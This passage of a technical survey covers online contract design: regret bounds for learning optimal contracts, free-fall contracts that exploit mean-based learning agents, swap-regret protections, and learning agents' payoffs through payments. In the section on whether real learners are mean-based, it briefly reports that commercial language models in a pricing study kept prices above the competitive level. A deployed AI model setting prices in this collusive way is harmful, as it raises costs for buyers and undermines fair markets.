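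The lower bound, T^(1−1/(m+2)), comes from dividing the space into cubes of side length ε and hiding a slightly better contract in one of them. The two bounds differ because there are only (1/ε)ᵐ such cubes, far fewer than the cones needed to cover the same space.

### The exact rate for general contracts

*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, September 2026) closed the gap. It showed that the best possible regret for a fixed number of outcomes is of order T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors.

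| Number of outcomes | Exponent in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound | Exponent in their upper bound | Exact exponent | Rounds for an average loss of 0.1 at the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 10¹¹ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how fast the requirement grows.

The older lower bound cannot be right as stated, because the exact exponents are below it. With two outcomes, for example, a linear contract is optimal, so regret of order T^(2/3) is achievable, but the older formula would require at least T^(3/4). Ai and colleagues found that the proof counts m outcomes besides failure, or m + 1 in all. Correcting the count changes the formula to T^(m/(m+1)), but the proof has another error when there are more than two outcomes. It lowers the cost of one action slightly and checks each payment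 separately to see whether the agent would take that action. However, the agent's losses from several unfavourable payments add up, and he gets the cost reduction only once.

Ai and colleagues' own lower bound fixes this step. In their hard cases, contracts earn the principal at most 1/2, except in one small region where they earn about ε more. That region could be in any of about (1/ε)^(m−1) places, and the principal has to try each place about 1/ε² times to detect the difference. This takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds, even if all agents are identical.

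To match this bound, their algorithm needs a better way to cover the space than narrow cones. Adding the same amount to every payment does not affect which actions are best for the agent, so only m − 1 payment differences matter. When payments change, the agent shifts on balance towards outcomes whose pay has risen. Ai and colleagues use this to give each contract new coordinates, adding each outcome's probability to its payment difference. Two contracts that are close in these coordinates must be close in both payments and outcome probabilities, so they earn the principal similar amounts. About (1/ε)^(m−1) points are then enough to cover the space.

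The principal does not know the outcome probabilities, but she can search for a contract whose payments plus probabilities match chosen targets. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if idle and 0.8 if he works, and working costs him 0.3. He works once the payment for success reaches 0.5. At that point, the payment plus the probability of success is 1.3, which the principal sets as her target. If she pays 0.49, the total averages 0.69, so she raises the payment. If she pays 0.6, the total averages 1.4, so she lowers it. Her adjustments shrink over time, and the payment settles near 0.5 although she never sees the agent's action. The full algorithm runs one such search for each point on a grid of targets and gives more rounds to the searches that earn the most.

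The result suggests that a principal should be careful about how finely she classifies outcomes, because more categories can improve the best contract but also make it harder to find. With ten categories and a million rounds, the formula gives an average loss of about 0.28 per round, compared with 0.01 if she merges them into success and failure. She would do better with two categories unless using ten improves the best contract by more than that difference. The calculation again leaves out constants, and the rates are for the worst case, in which the agent may have an enormous number of actions.

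### Agents with few actions

The hard cases need a number of actions that grows exponentially with m, so learning might be easier when the agent has only a few. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for a single type of agent in *Learning Optimal Contracts*. Their algorithm posts the same contract many times to estimate the probability of each outcome under it. If the estimate is close to an earlier one, the algorithm treats both as coming from the same action. It then looks for the boundaries between regions of contracts that lead to different actions. Whenever it discovers a new action, or finds that two actions it had treated as different are too similar to separate, it starts mapping the regions again. It uses the completed map to compute a good contract.

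The regret is of order mⁿT^(4/5) for m outcomes and n actions, so the exponent of T no longer depends on the number of outcomes. But with ten outcomes and three actions, the factor mⁿ is 1,000, and the bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after 10¹⁵ rounds. With three outcomes, Ai and colleagues' algorithm has a better exponent, 3/4, and works for any number of actions. Neither result therefore gives a useful guarantee to a principal who expects to make a few thousand hires, unless there are very few outcomes.

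The principal also needs a limit on payments here. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that without one, no fixed number of rounds is enough, because the best contract may require a payment higher than any she has tried.

Poiani and colleagues obtain much faster rates for an agent who only chooses between working and shirking. Their principal knows the outcome probabilities of both actions and the effort they require, but not the agent's cost per unit of effort. His choice depends only on how much more he expects to be paid for working than for shirking. This difference sets a threshold, and agents with costs below it work. The principal can compute the cheapest contract for each threshold, so she searches for only one number, however many outcomes there are.

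Poiani and colleagues space the thresholds unevenly, because even spacing would not be good enough when payments cannot exceed 1. The cheapest contract first pays for the outcomes that are the strongest evidence of work. Once those payments reach the limit, raising the threshold requires paying for weaker evidence, and the cost of doing so can increase steeply. Their algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3) even if an adversary picks the sequence of agents' costs, and no algorithm has a better rate.

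### Ordered outcomes and better feedback

Learning is also easier under the assumption that effort has regular effects. In *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024), Chen and colleagues assume that costlier actions make the result more likely to reach any given level and that additional effort has diminishing returns. According to Poiani and colleagues, the regret over T rounds with m outcomes is then of order m^(11/21)T^(20/21), apart from logarithms. The exponent of T, about 0.952, does not grow with m, but it is lower than the exact exponent for unrestricted problems only if there are more than 20 outcomes. Even without the factor for m, bringing the average loss down to 0.1 would take 10²¹ rounds. Zuo's *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also uses diminishing returns to show that a polynomial number of rounds is enough when all agents are identical.

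These assumptions are plausible for many jobs, but they exclude any job in which an easier method achieves the best result more often than a harder one. Learning does not require perfectly rational agents. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi and colleagues obtain regret similar to that of Zhu and colleagues' algorithm when agents choose only approximately best actions.

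Better feedback can help more than assumptions about effort. Dütting and colleagues show that if the principal learns each agent's full type after his round, her regret for general contracts is only of order √(mT). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, this is about 3,000, compared with about 285,000 when she sees outcomes alone. The difficulty is therefore mainly in learning what each action does, rather than which types are common. For linear contracts, Poiani and colleagues cite an even larger improvement, with regret growing only like log log T if the principal could observe her expected payoff in each round instead of one random outcome.

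Repeated dealings with one type of agent also help when there are only two actions, a case in which Poiani and colleagues reduce the regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The principal runs a binary search for the agent's cost, posting each test contract often enough to tell from the outcomes whether he is working. She then settles on a contract that pays slightly more than the estimated minimum, to allow for small errors. The search works only because the agent responds to each offer as if it were the last. If he expected further offers, he could shirk even when the pay was sufficient, to make his cost look higher than it is.

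## Exploiting and benefiting from an agent that learns

So far, only the principal has had to learn, and agents have always known their best response to an offer. New employees rarely do, and it takes them weeks to learn how much effort the job takes and which results earn money. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who employs one such agent for T rounds. She knows T and all the agent's costs and outcome probabilities, and she may change the contract in any round. The agent chooses actions based on how well they have paid in the past, instead of working out the best response to the current contract.

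If the principal repeats the same contract, the agent's learning makes little difference. An agent whose average regret tends to zero will almost always take a best response in the long run, so the principal earns about as much per round as she would by offering the contract once. She can sometimes earn more by changing the contract over time.

### Learning from past payoffs

Suppose the agent keeps a score for every action. The score is the total payoff the action would have earned him under all the contracts so far, whether or not he took it. *Multiplicative weights*, a common learning algorithm, chooses action i with probability proportional to

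e^(ησᵢ),

where σᵢ is the action's score and η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The agent therefore chooses an action whose score is D below the leader's only e^(−ηD) times as often as the leader. With a million rounds and η = 0.001, an action that is 10,000 behind gets one turn for every 22,000 that the leader gets.

Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg defined a wider class of such algorithms in 2018. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's score is more than γT below another's. It is *mean-based* if this holds for some γ that tends to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based if the agent knows T and uses a suitable constant learning rate.

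Under linear contracts, an action with expected reward Rᵢ and cost cᵢ has a score of t(ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ) after t rounds, where ᾱ is the average share so far. The action with the highest score is therefore the best response to ᾱ. A mean-based agent in effect responds to this average, which may be very different from the current offer.

### Paying first and then stopping

In Guruganesh and colleagues' example, a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the agent idles, it incurs no cost and the project always fails. With moderate effort, which costs the agent 1/6, the project succeeds half the time. With full effort, which costs 1/2, it always succeeds. The critical values are 1/3 and 2/3. The principal earns 1/3 per round at either value, the most any fixed contract can earn.

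Now suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 and nothing after that. Ignoring the small extra payment and the agent's occasional other choices, the totals are:

| After round | Average share so far | Score of idleness | Score of moderate effort | Score of full effort | Principal's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2/3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
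| 900 | 4/9 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 350 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 | 0 |

In the first half, moderate and full effort both earn the agent about 1/6 per round. The small extra payment gives full effort the higher score, so he chooses it, and the principal keeps 1/3. Once pay stops, the score of full effort falls by 1/2 per round and that of moderate effort by only 1/6, so moderate effort has the highest score almost at once. Its remaining 100 points from the paid rounds keep it above idleness for another 600 rounds. The agent works unpaid during those rounds, and the principal keeps the whole expected reward of 1/2. Over the 1,200 rounds, she averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract, and the agent gains nothing overall.

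Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because after the switch the average share falls steadily through the ranges in which the agent prefers each action. The principal has to time the switch correctly. If she stopped paying after round 480, the agent would stop working at round 960 and she would average only 1/3. If she waited until round 900, she would average 0.375.

### Regret and swap regret

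The agent has almost no regret in the usual sense. He earned 0, the same as he would have earned from idleness or moderate effort in every round, and full effort in every round would have lost him 200. Yet he would have done better to stop working when the pay stopped.

Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. Let uₜ(a) be the agent's payoff from action a in round t, and let aₜ be the action he chose. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, define swap regret as the largest value of

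Σₜ [uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

over all rules φ that assign a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

In the example, the best rule replaces moderate effort with idleness and leaves full effort unchanged. This gains the agent 1/6 in each of the 600 unpaid rounds, so his swap regret is 100. Over T rounds it is T/12, which grows linearly.

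### Why free fall is the best plan for linear contracts

If the principal uses only linear contracts, no other plan guarantees her a higher average payoff against every mean-based agent as T grows. Guruganesh and colleagues prove this by turning any other plan into this one step by step, without lowering her payoff.

First, while the agent keeps taking the same action, the principal can replace her offers with their average. This changes neither what she pays nor what the agent does afterwards. Second, if the average share exactly equals a critical value, she can raise it slightly so that the agent takes the more productive of the two tied actions. After these changes, the agent switches only to less productive actions.

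The last step moves all payments to the beginning. Suppose that in the example, just as the average share starts to fall from 2/3, the principal offers 0.2 for 100 rounds. The agent makes a moderate effort, and the principal earns 100 · 0.8 · 1/2 = 40. She could instead offer 2/3 for 30 rounds and nothing for 70. The offers again add up to 20, so the average share after the 100 rounds is the same. During the first 30 rounds, however, the average stays at 2/3, which lets her induce full effort, and she earns 30 · 1/3 + 70 · 1/2 = 45 in total. Repeating this change leaves one period with a fixed share followed by one without pay.

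The best free-fall contract starts at a critical value and ends when the average share reaches the same critical value or a lower one. With n actions, the principal can find this contract quickly by checking every such pair of values.

The result extends to non-linear contracts if the principal only scales one fixed list of payments up and down. If she can also change which outcomes she pays for, free fall may no longer be optimal. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which free fall earns at most 0.753 per round and another plan earns at least 0.764. A linear program can find the best payments and timing once the sequence of the agent's actions is known, but nobody knows how long that sequence may have to be, or whether any algorithm can always find the best plan.

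Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, for games in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against a known mean-based learner, unless P = NP. Their hard cases are not contract problems, so whether such an algorithm exists for general contracts remains open.

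### When both sides gain

A mean-based agent almost always takes the leading action, so his total payoff stays close to the leading score. By the end, he has earned about what he would have earned under a fixed share equal to the average offer. He therefore loses from free fall if this average is below the best fixed share, and he can gain if it is above.

In the example, the average share ends at 1/3, and fixed shares of 1/3 and 2/3 are tied for best. A small change in costs breaks the tie. If moderate effort costs 0.17, the best fixed share is 0.66, which earns the agent 0.16 per round. Under the best free-fall contract, he earns nothing and the principal's average payoff rises from 0.34 to 0.42. If moderate effort costs 0.16, the agent already earns nothing under the best fixed share, so free fall does not make him worse off.

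In the worst cases for linear contracts, both sides can gain if the principal changes the agent's share over time. In the earlier three-action case, expected rewards were 1, 10 and 100, and costs were 0, 8.1 and 97.2. Suppose the free action now produces 1.01 instead of 1. The best fixed share is then zero, which earns the principal 1.01 per round and the agent nothing. She can instead offer 99% for the first 91% of the rounds and nothing after that. While she pays, the agent takes the most productive action, which earns her 1 and him 1.8 per round. When she stops, he switches to the middle action and produces 10 per round for her until the end. Over all the rounds, she earns an average of 1.81 per round and he earns 0.91.

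High pay makes the agent far more productive, but under a fixed contract the principal would get almost none of the benefit. She can recover part of it later through free fall. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with n actions, welfare can rise by a factor proportional to n and the agent's payoff by a factor proportional to log n. The effect persists when the numbers change slightly. They contrast this with repeated auctions, where a seller can take the entire surplus from a mean-based buyer.

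### Agents with no swap regret

Free fall fails against an agent whose average swap regret tends to zero. If we group the rounds by the action the agent took, his action in each group must be close to a best response to the group's average contract, because otherwise he would have gained by switching to another action in those rounds. The principal's payoff from a given action is linear in the payments, so in each group she earns what the average contract would have earned her. That is at most slightly more than the payoff from the best fixed contract.

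Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, already showed how much this protection can matter in other games. In their example, a player can earn at most 0 by committing to one strategy against an opponent who best-responds, but can earn about 1 per round against a mean-based learner.

Lin and Chen (2024) show in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that if the agent's swap regret averages δ per round, the principal can gain at most order δ over the best fixed payoff by changing her offers. With a suitable fixed contract, she falls short of that payoff by at most order √δ. The possible loss is larger because an agent who gives up δ on average may, with probability √δ, take an action that is √δ worse for him and much worse for her.

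In the case where both sides gained from free fall, the agent would lose 0.91 per round with this protection, because the principal would have no reason to offer him anything. An agent can therefore benefit from using the cruder algorithm if the principal knows he uses it. If the agent has only two actions, such as working and shirking, regret and swap regret are equivalent, and the principal cannot exploit an agent with vanishing regret by changing offers.

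The protection also has limits. Lin and Chen note that it can fail if the agent has private information, as bidders in auctions do. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that in polytope games, a broader class, a learner has to satisfy a stricter condition, no profile swap regret, to rule out manipulation. Teams are also more vulnerable than individuals. Collina and colleagues give a case in which several independent learners each have no swap regret, but an opponent still gains by changing strategy over time. Their algorithms protect the whole group by computing an equilibrium among the learners in every round. No polynomial-time method can provide the same protection in all games unless such equilibria are easy to compute, which most computer scientists doubt.

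### When the principal does not know the end

A free-fall contract also requires the principal to know which round will be the last. In the example, she has no advantage if the last round is 600, because she has not yet stopped paying. She also has none if the rounds continue without pay until 1,500, because the agent stopped working at round 1,200.

Guruganesh and colleagues consider a principal who knows only that the work will last between T and kT rounds. She wants to be a fraction ε ahead of the best fixed share whenever it ends. Their proof tracks how much the principal can still gain by letting the average share fall. For linear contracts, this amount equals the agent's average profit per round so far. Each time the length of the work doubles, staying ahead uses up εP ln 2 of this profit, where P is her payoff from the best fixed share. The profit can't fall below zero, so she can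 stay ahead only if

k ≤ e^(V/(εP)),

where V is the agent's profit per round at the highest critical value.

In the example, V = 1/6 and P = 1/3, so the limit is e^(1/(2ε)). The principal cannot stay 20% ahead if the latest possible end time is more than about 12 times the earliest, or 10% ahead if it is more than about 148 times the earliest. Choosing a plan at random does not let her exceed these limits, and the true limits may be much lower. However, if free fall beats the best fixed share when she knows T, she can keep some advantage for any known k, though it may be tiny.

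### Whether real learners are mean-based

Guruganesh and colleagues cite evidence, including a study of bids in repeated auctions, that people's behaviour in repeated dealings is consistent with no-regret learning. This does not show that people are mean-based, because neither property implies the other, as Durmann and Kleber (2026) point out in *Mean-Based Algorithms*. For instance, if two actions keep overtaking each other by a small margin, a mean-based algorithm can pick the wrong one every time, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

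The definition is also hard to satisfy for an agent who sees only the payoff of the action he took. He has to try actions that seem bad to estimate their scores, but a mean-based agent is allowed to choose such actions only rarely. Durmann and Kleber show that this conflict limits how quickly γ can shrink if the agent also doesn't know how long the work will last.

The proof compares two situations that an agent cannot tell apart without trying action 2. Action 1 pays 1/2 per round in both, but in one of them action 2 starts to pay 1. After t rounds, the agent has only about 4γt more rounds to notice before action 2's score is so far ahead that he must abandon action 1. He tries action 2 with probability at most γ in each of those rounds, so his chance of noticing is at most about 4γ²t. That chance has to be close to 1, so γ cannot be much smaller than 1/(2√t).

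The best guarantee they obtain, for a version of Exp3 that adapts multiplicative weights to this limited feedback, shrinks only like (ln t/t)^(1/4). With three actions, the guaranteed γ stays above 0.1 for more than a billion rounds. In the free-fall example, moderate effort's cumulative payoff exceeds that of idleness by at most 1/6 of the number of rounds so far, so γ has to be well below 1/6 for the definition to predict much. By contrast, an agent who sees every action's payoff can use multiplicative weights and get γ below 0.05 within 10,000 rounds.

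Exp3 may perform much better than guaranteed. In simulations with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Durmann and Kleber's version learned only slightly more slowly than one with a more common setting. But they could not establish whether the common setting is mean-based.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call the mean-based condition "rather specific and fragile". They report that multiplicative weights loses the property if the learning rate decreases over time, as it usually does when the agent doesn't know T. Durmann and Kleber prove that their version, which multiplies the whole past score by the current rate, keeps the property when the rate decreases. The two results probably concern different ways of lowering the rate. If the agent instead multiplies each round's payoff by that round's rate, early payoffs count for more than later ones.

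Losing the property in this way would not protect the agent. With a rate proportional to 1/√t, he would still choose moderate effort over idleness until about round 2,400 in the example, after 600 paid rounds and 1,800 unpaid ones. He would end up 200 worse off than if he had never worked.

The agent would protect himself by taking the current contract into account. Nisan and Zerah note that multiplicative weights also stops being mean-based if the agent uses extra information, for instance by keeping separate scores for different circumstances. If he did this for paid and unpaid rounds, he would soon learn to do nothing in the unpaid ones. Free fall therefore works best when the agent cannot easily tell that the terms have changed, as when a manager quietly stops rewarding extra effort.

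Some learning agents also take the future into account. Q-learning, a standard method for training software agents, values an action by its immediate payoff plus the payoffs it is likely to lead to. In pricing simulations that Nisan and Zerah discuss, Q-learning sellers kept prices well above the competitive level, and so did commercial language models in a separate study. Nisan and Zerah prove, however, that mean-based sellers would almost always end up near the competitive price in this market. Agents that consider the future may therefore respond to a free-fall contract quite differently from mean-based agents, so a principal would have to find out how her agent learns before relying on such a contract.

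## Paying learners whose goals or methods are unknown

The principal has to know the agent's costs, his outcome probabilities and the kind of algorithm he uses to plan a free-fall contract. The results below do without some or all of this knowledge and differ mainly in what each party still knows.

### When nobody can predict the conditions of the work

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* considers repeated work whose conditions change from round to round. Effort may be productive in one round and useless in the next, and both parties learn which only after the round. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that the principal and agent start with the same probabilities for these conditions. The paper instead allows any sequence of conditions, even one that an adversary picks. The principal knows what each action costs the agent and what it produces under each condition. She does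 not know his learning algorithm and need not see his actions.

The principal's policy regret is how much more she would have earned on average by using the best fixed contract throughout, given that the agent would have behaved differently under it.

In each round, the principal forecasts the probability of every condition and offers a contract that would do well if the forecast were correct. Her forecasts have to be calibrated, meaning that effort should succeed in about 70% of the rounds in which she gives it a 70% chance of succeeding. Known algorithms can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of conditions. She never bases a contract on the agent's past actions, so he cannot get better terms later by acting against his own interest now.

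### Why low regret is not enough

Suppose effort costs the agent 0.2 per round and produces a reward of 1 in half of the rounds, in no predictable order, and nothing in the rest. An agent who cannot tell good rounds from bad works only for a share of at least 40%, so the principal earns at most 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.3 per round. If the agent can tell them apart, it works in the good rounds for any share above 20%, so a fixed share of 21% or 22% earns the principal at least 1/2 · 0.78 = 0.39.

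Suppose an agent can tell good rounds from bad ones, through luck or private knowledge, but uses this ability selectively. If the first round is good, he uses it only if the principal's first offer was an odd number of percent. If the first round is bad, he uses it only if her first offer was even. Whatever she offers first, the first round may lead him to ignore what he knows. She then earns at most 0.3, although she would have earned at least 0.39 by offering 21% in every round if the first was good, or 22% if it was bad.

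This agent has no regret in the usual sense, because he does at least as well as any fixed response to each contract when he ignores his knowledge, and better when he uses it. He can switch to a standard algorithm as soon as one of his predictions fails, so his regret stays low on every other sequence too. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, prove that requiring low swap regret under each contract does not solve the problem either.

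*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* therefore introduces a stricter measure, counterfactual internal regret. It compares the agent's payoff with what he could have earned by using all the information his behaviour reveals, including how he would have behaved under fixed contracts the principal did not choose. In the example, his response to a different first offer would reveal that he can recognize good rounds. At a share of 40%, he earns nothing by working in every round but would earn 1/2 · (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1 by working only in the good ones, so his counterfactual regret is 0.1 per round.

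If this regret tends to zero and the agent knows no more than the principal, then under some conditions on the payoffs, her policy regret also tends to zero. If the agent may know more, the principal can still lose up to the difference between her best and worst payoffs over everything he might know.

Collina and colleagues instead have the principal recommend an action with each contract. They assume that, across rounds with the same contract and recommendation, the agent has low swap regret and his choices are unrelated to the conditions. Both assumptions hold for an agent who always follows the recommendation and for one who best-responds to a common prior, so they are weaker than the usual assumption. However, they also cover what the agent would have done under other contracts, and the principal cannot observe that behavior.

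### Avoiding near-ties

Forecasts are never exact, so the principal cannot predict what an agent will do when two actions are almost equally good for the agent. The 2020 mechanism relies on the assumption that such actions are also almost equally good for the principal, but this is false for many contracts. For linear contracts, Collina and colleagues remove the need for this assumption by raising the agent's share until one action is clearly best for the agent.

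In the website example, the agent nets the same from the careful and the passable job when its share is 50%. At 55%, it nets 1.3 from the careful job and 1.2 from the passable one, and the principal's payoff falls only from 3 to 2.7. With n actions, ties occur at no more than n − 1 shares, so there is always a nearby share with a small safety margin. This does not work for every kind of contract problem, and Collina and colleagues give a case with two permitted contracts and two actions in which the principal cannot avoid a harmful near-tie.

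They also use forecasts that only have to be right on average over certain groups of rounds, such as those in which the forecast leads to the same contract and recommendation. The resulting regret bound grows only linearly with the number of possible conditions, while full calibration requires a number of rounds that grows exponentially with it.

For linear contracts, the average policy regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds. The general bound allows a better rate, T^(−1/5), if the safety margin and the spacing between the shares the principal considers are both of that order. Reaching 0.1 then still takes 100,000 rounds.

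### Using payments to learn what an agent wants

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who knows neither the agent's payoffs nor his algorithm. She knows only which actions he has, that each is worth between 0 and 1 to him, and that his regret over T rounds is at most C√T for some constant C. The agent may not know his own payoffs at the start. Unlike in the contract model, the principal sees his actions and pays for them directly, so the results apply when she can observe how the agent works.

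A principal learns little about a learning agent's payoffs by raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it, because the agent also responds to earlier payments. If he has so far earned K more than any fixed action would have earned him, he can do anything for about the next K rounds without having regret.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by making the principal learn too. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and the principal starts by paying 1 for either. Whenever he takes one, she lowers its payment slightly and raises the other's by the same amount. If A is worth 0.7 to him and B is worth 0.3, the payments approach 0.8 and 1.2 on average. Both actions then give him a total of 1.5, and she can infer from the difference between the payments that he values A at 0.4 more than B. She cannot learn the absolute values, because adding the same amount to both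 would not change his behaviour.

The method works because the principal also uses a no-regret algorithm, adjusting her payments to keep the agent's total payoff low. Paying 0.8 and 1.2 throughout would have limited him to 1.5 per round, so he cannot average much more than that. Neither action can be worth clearly more than 1.5 under her average payments, because he would then regret not having taken it every time. Since the two actions' values average 1.5, neither can be much lower.

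With m actions, learning the payoff differences to within ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds, where C reflects how much regret the agent may have. Every method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, because over fewer rounds an agent with that much regret could be acting on slightly different payoffs.

When several agents' payoffs depend on one another's actions, the principal studies one agent at a time. She tells the others what to do and pays them 2 for doing it. Each agent has low regret under each instruction separately, so his experience under one does not distort what she learns under another. The number of rounds she needs is polynomial in the number of combinations of actions, but ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. The lower bound also grows with this number, so a better algorithm could not avoid the growth.

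Learning is also expensive. In the example with A and B, the principal pays about 1 per round, the most that any action can be worth to the agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total payment must grow with the number of rounds needed. In their example, one agent's favourite action makes everyone else's choices irrelevant, so the principal must pay him 1 in every round when she wants to learn about the others.

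### Steering agents once their payoffs are known

The principal can then steer the agents by using what she has learned to compute the most profitable set of instructions and payments that gives no agent a reason to disobey. She adds a little to each payment to cover errors in her estimates, and a further margin ρ so that obeying is clearly better.

An agent with regret of at most C√T can disobey in at most about C√T/ρ rounds. The margin and the disobedience together cost her about

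ρ + C/(ρ√T)

per round, which is smallest when ρ is of order T^(−1/4). Including the cost of learning, her average payoff falls short of the best plan's by an amount of the same order, multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the game. Even a principal who knew every payoff from the start could not be sure of beating the best plan by more than order T^(−1/2), since the agents might be using algorithms with no swap regret.

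### Local search against a mean-based agent

In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025), the principal knows that the agent is mean-based but does not know his payoffs. Each side sees the other's strategy after every round. The principal cannot make separate payments to learn what the agent wants, so she can only learn it by varying her own strategy in the game.

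A mean-based agent responds to the principal's average past strategy, so testing a very different strategy is slow. Suppose the principal uses linear contracts and the agent's average share of the reward after 1,000 rounds is 20%. To see how the agent responds to an average of 60%, the principal would have to give the agent the entire reward for another 1,000 rounds. Getting back to 20% would then take 4,000 rounds without pay. Earlier work that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite shows that finding the best fixed strategy in this way can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the agent's actions.

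They therefore look for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a strategy that the principal cannot improve much with small changes. Their algorithm adjusts her average strategy in small steps. While the agent's response stays the same, her payoff changes smoothly, so she can move in the direction that improves it. When she can improve no further this way, she looks for nearby boundaries where the agent's response would change. She continues searching along each boundary she finds, which leaves fewer directions to check.

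The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of the agent's actions, unless the payoffs are specially arranged to make the search hard. It is exponential in 1/ε, where ε measures how much improvement the principal is willing to miss. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable.

A local optimum can also be poor. In the website example, paying nothing is a local optimum because the agent stays idle at every share below 1/4, so the principal earns 0 at all of them. A principal who made only small changes to the share would have no reason to move towards the shares that earn her 3. In some other games, such as those that model where to place security patrols, every local optimum is as good for the principal as the global one.

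### Using a private type against the agent

A principal can also use what she learns about an agent to take his profit. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies this in repeated trade rather than hidden effort. The agent is a buyer who knows what a good is worth to him but has to learn what each possible bid gets him and costs him. The principal is a seller who knows the buyer's algorithm and the probability of each valuation, but not his actual valuation. The buyer doesn't know these probabilities or whether the seller uses his past choices to set her terms.

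Suppose the good is worth 1 to 60% of buyers and 2 to the rest. A seller who must choose one price charges 1, which earns her 1 per round and leaves a high-value buyer a profit of 1. If she can adapt her price, she charges 1.5 at first. A low-value buyer learns not to buy, and a high-value buyer keeps buying. She then charges each buyer just under his valuation and earns almost 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4 on average. Okumura proves that a seller can take the whole surplus in this way from any buyer with a no-regret algorithm.

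Low swap regret does not protect the buyer. According to Collina and colleagues' 2026 paper on groups of learners, a single learner's no-regret algorithm is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. Non-manipulable means that an opponent, whatever its goals, does best by keeping to one strategy. For a seller who knows the buyer's valuation, that strategy is a fixed price just below the valuation, which leaves the buyer almost no surplus.

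Other algorithms fail because they try every action and then always choose the one that seemed best. The seller can therefore offer good terms during the trial period and worse ones afterwards.

Okumura's algorithm prevents both kinds of exploitation. The buyer first tries every action on a schedule that does not depend on his valuation and records the average terms of each. He then looks for his best action, and stops trading for good if the terms do not stay close to those he recorded. The seller therefore has to set her terms before she knows his valuation, and she would lose all future sales if she changed them later.

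In the long run, every buyer keeps at least the profit he would make if the seller chose her best terms using only her initial knowledge. In the example, the high-value buyer keeps 1. If 60% of buyers had the high valuation, the seller would charge 2 from the start, so the guarantee would be zero. If the seller's terms do not depend on the buyer's choices, the buyer learns about as fast as any algorithm can.

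The protection depends on the buyer committing to leave even when staying would still be profitable. It suits stable markets best, because the buyer would leave for good even if the terms changed for a harmless reason, such as a rise in the seller's costs.

### Choosing an algorithm for an unknown opponent

An agent may also have some idea of what the principal wants. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), both sides know the learner's payoffs, but the learner knows only the probability that the opponent has each of k possible payoff functions. The opponent finds out which algorithm the learner has chosen and plays whatever is best for her over the whole game.

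Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to find the learner's best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time, although the one-round version of this problem is NP-hard. They describe an algorithm by its menu, the set of average outcomes an opponent can bring about against it. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains those outcomes and more. The best algorithm adds an outcome for each possible opponent, chosen so that the opponent prefers it and the learner does well. If the opponent departs from the agreed path to that outcome, the learner switches to an algorithm with no swap regret. The added outcomes can benefit both sides, as some free-fall contracts do.

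Finding the best algorithm appears to be harder if the learner is willing to have regret. The known method takes time exponential in the smaller of k and the size of the game, and one of its main steps is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm exists for a learner who only wants to maximize his payoff against the worst possible opponent. It starts with an optimistic target payoff and lowers it whenever play shows that the target can't be reached. The learner gets nearly the highest payoff he can guarantee, without computing it.

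## Contracts for tasks with many steps

In the repeated problems so far, what the agent did in one round did not change the work in the next. Many jobs instead have steps that depend on earlier ones. A web designer who structures a site badly in the first week makes every later step harder, so a client who pays by stages has to consider how each payment affects the designer's later choices.

The standard model for such decisions is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the process is in a state, which describes everything that matters for the future. The agent takes an action, which has an immediate cost or reward and determines how likely each next state is. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and the best policy maximizes the total payoff over all steps.

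*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) places a contract problem in every state. The principal sees the state and offers a contract, and the agent then chooses a hidden action. The outcome determines the payment, the principal's reward and the probabilities of the next state.

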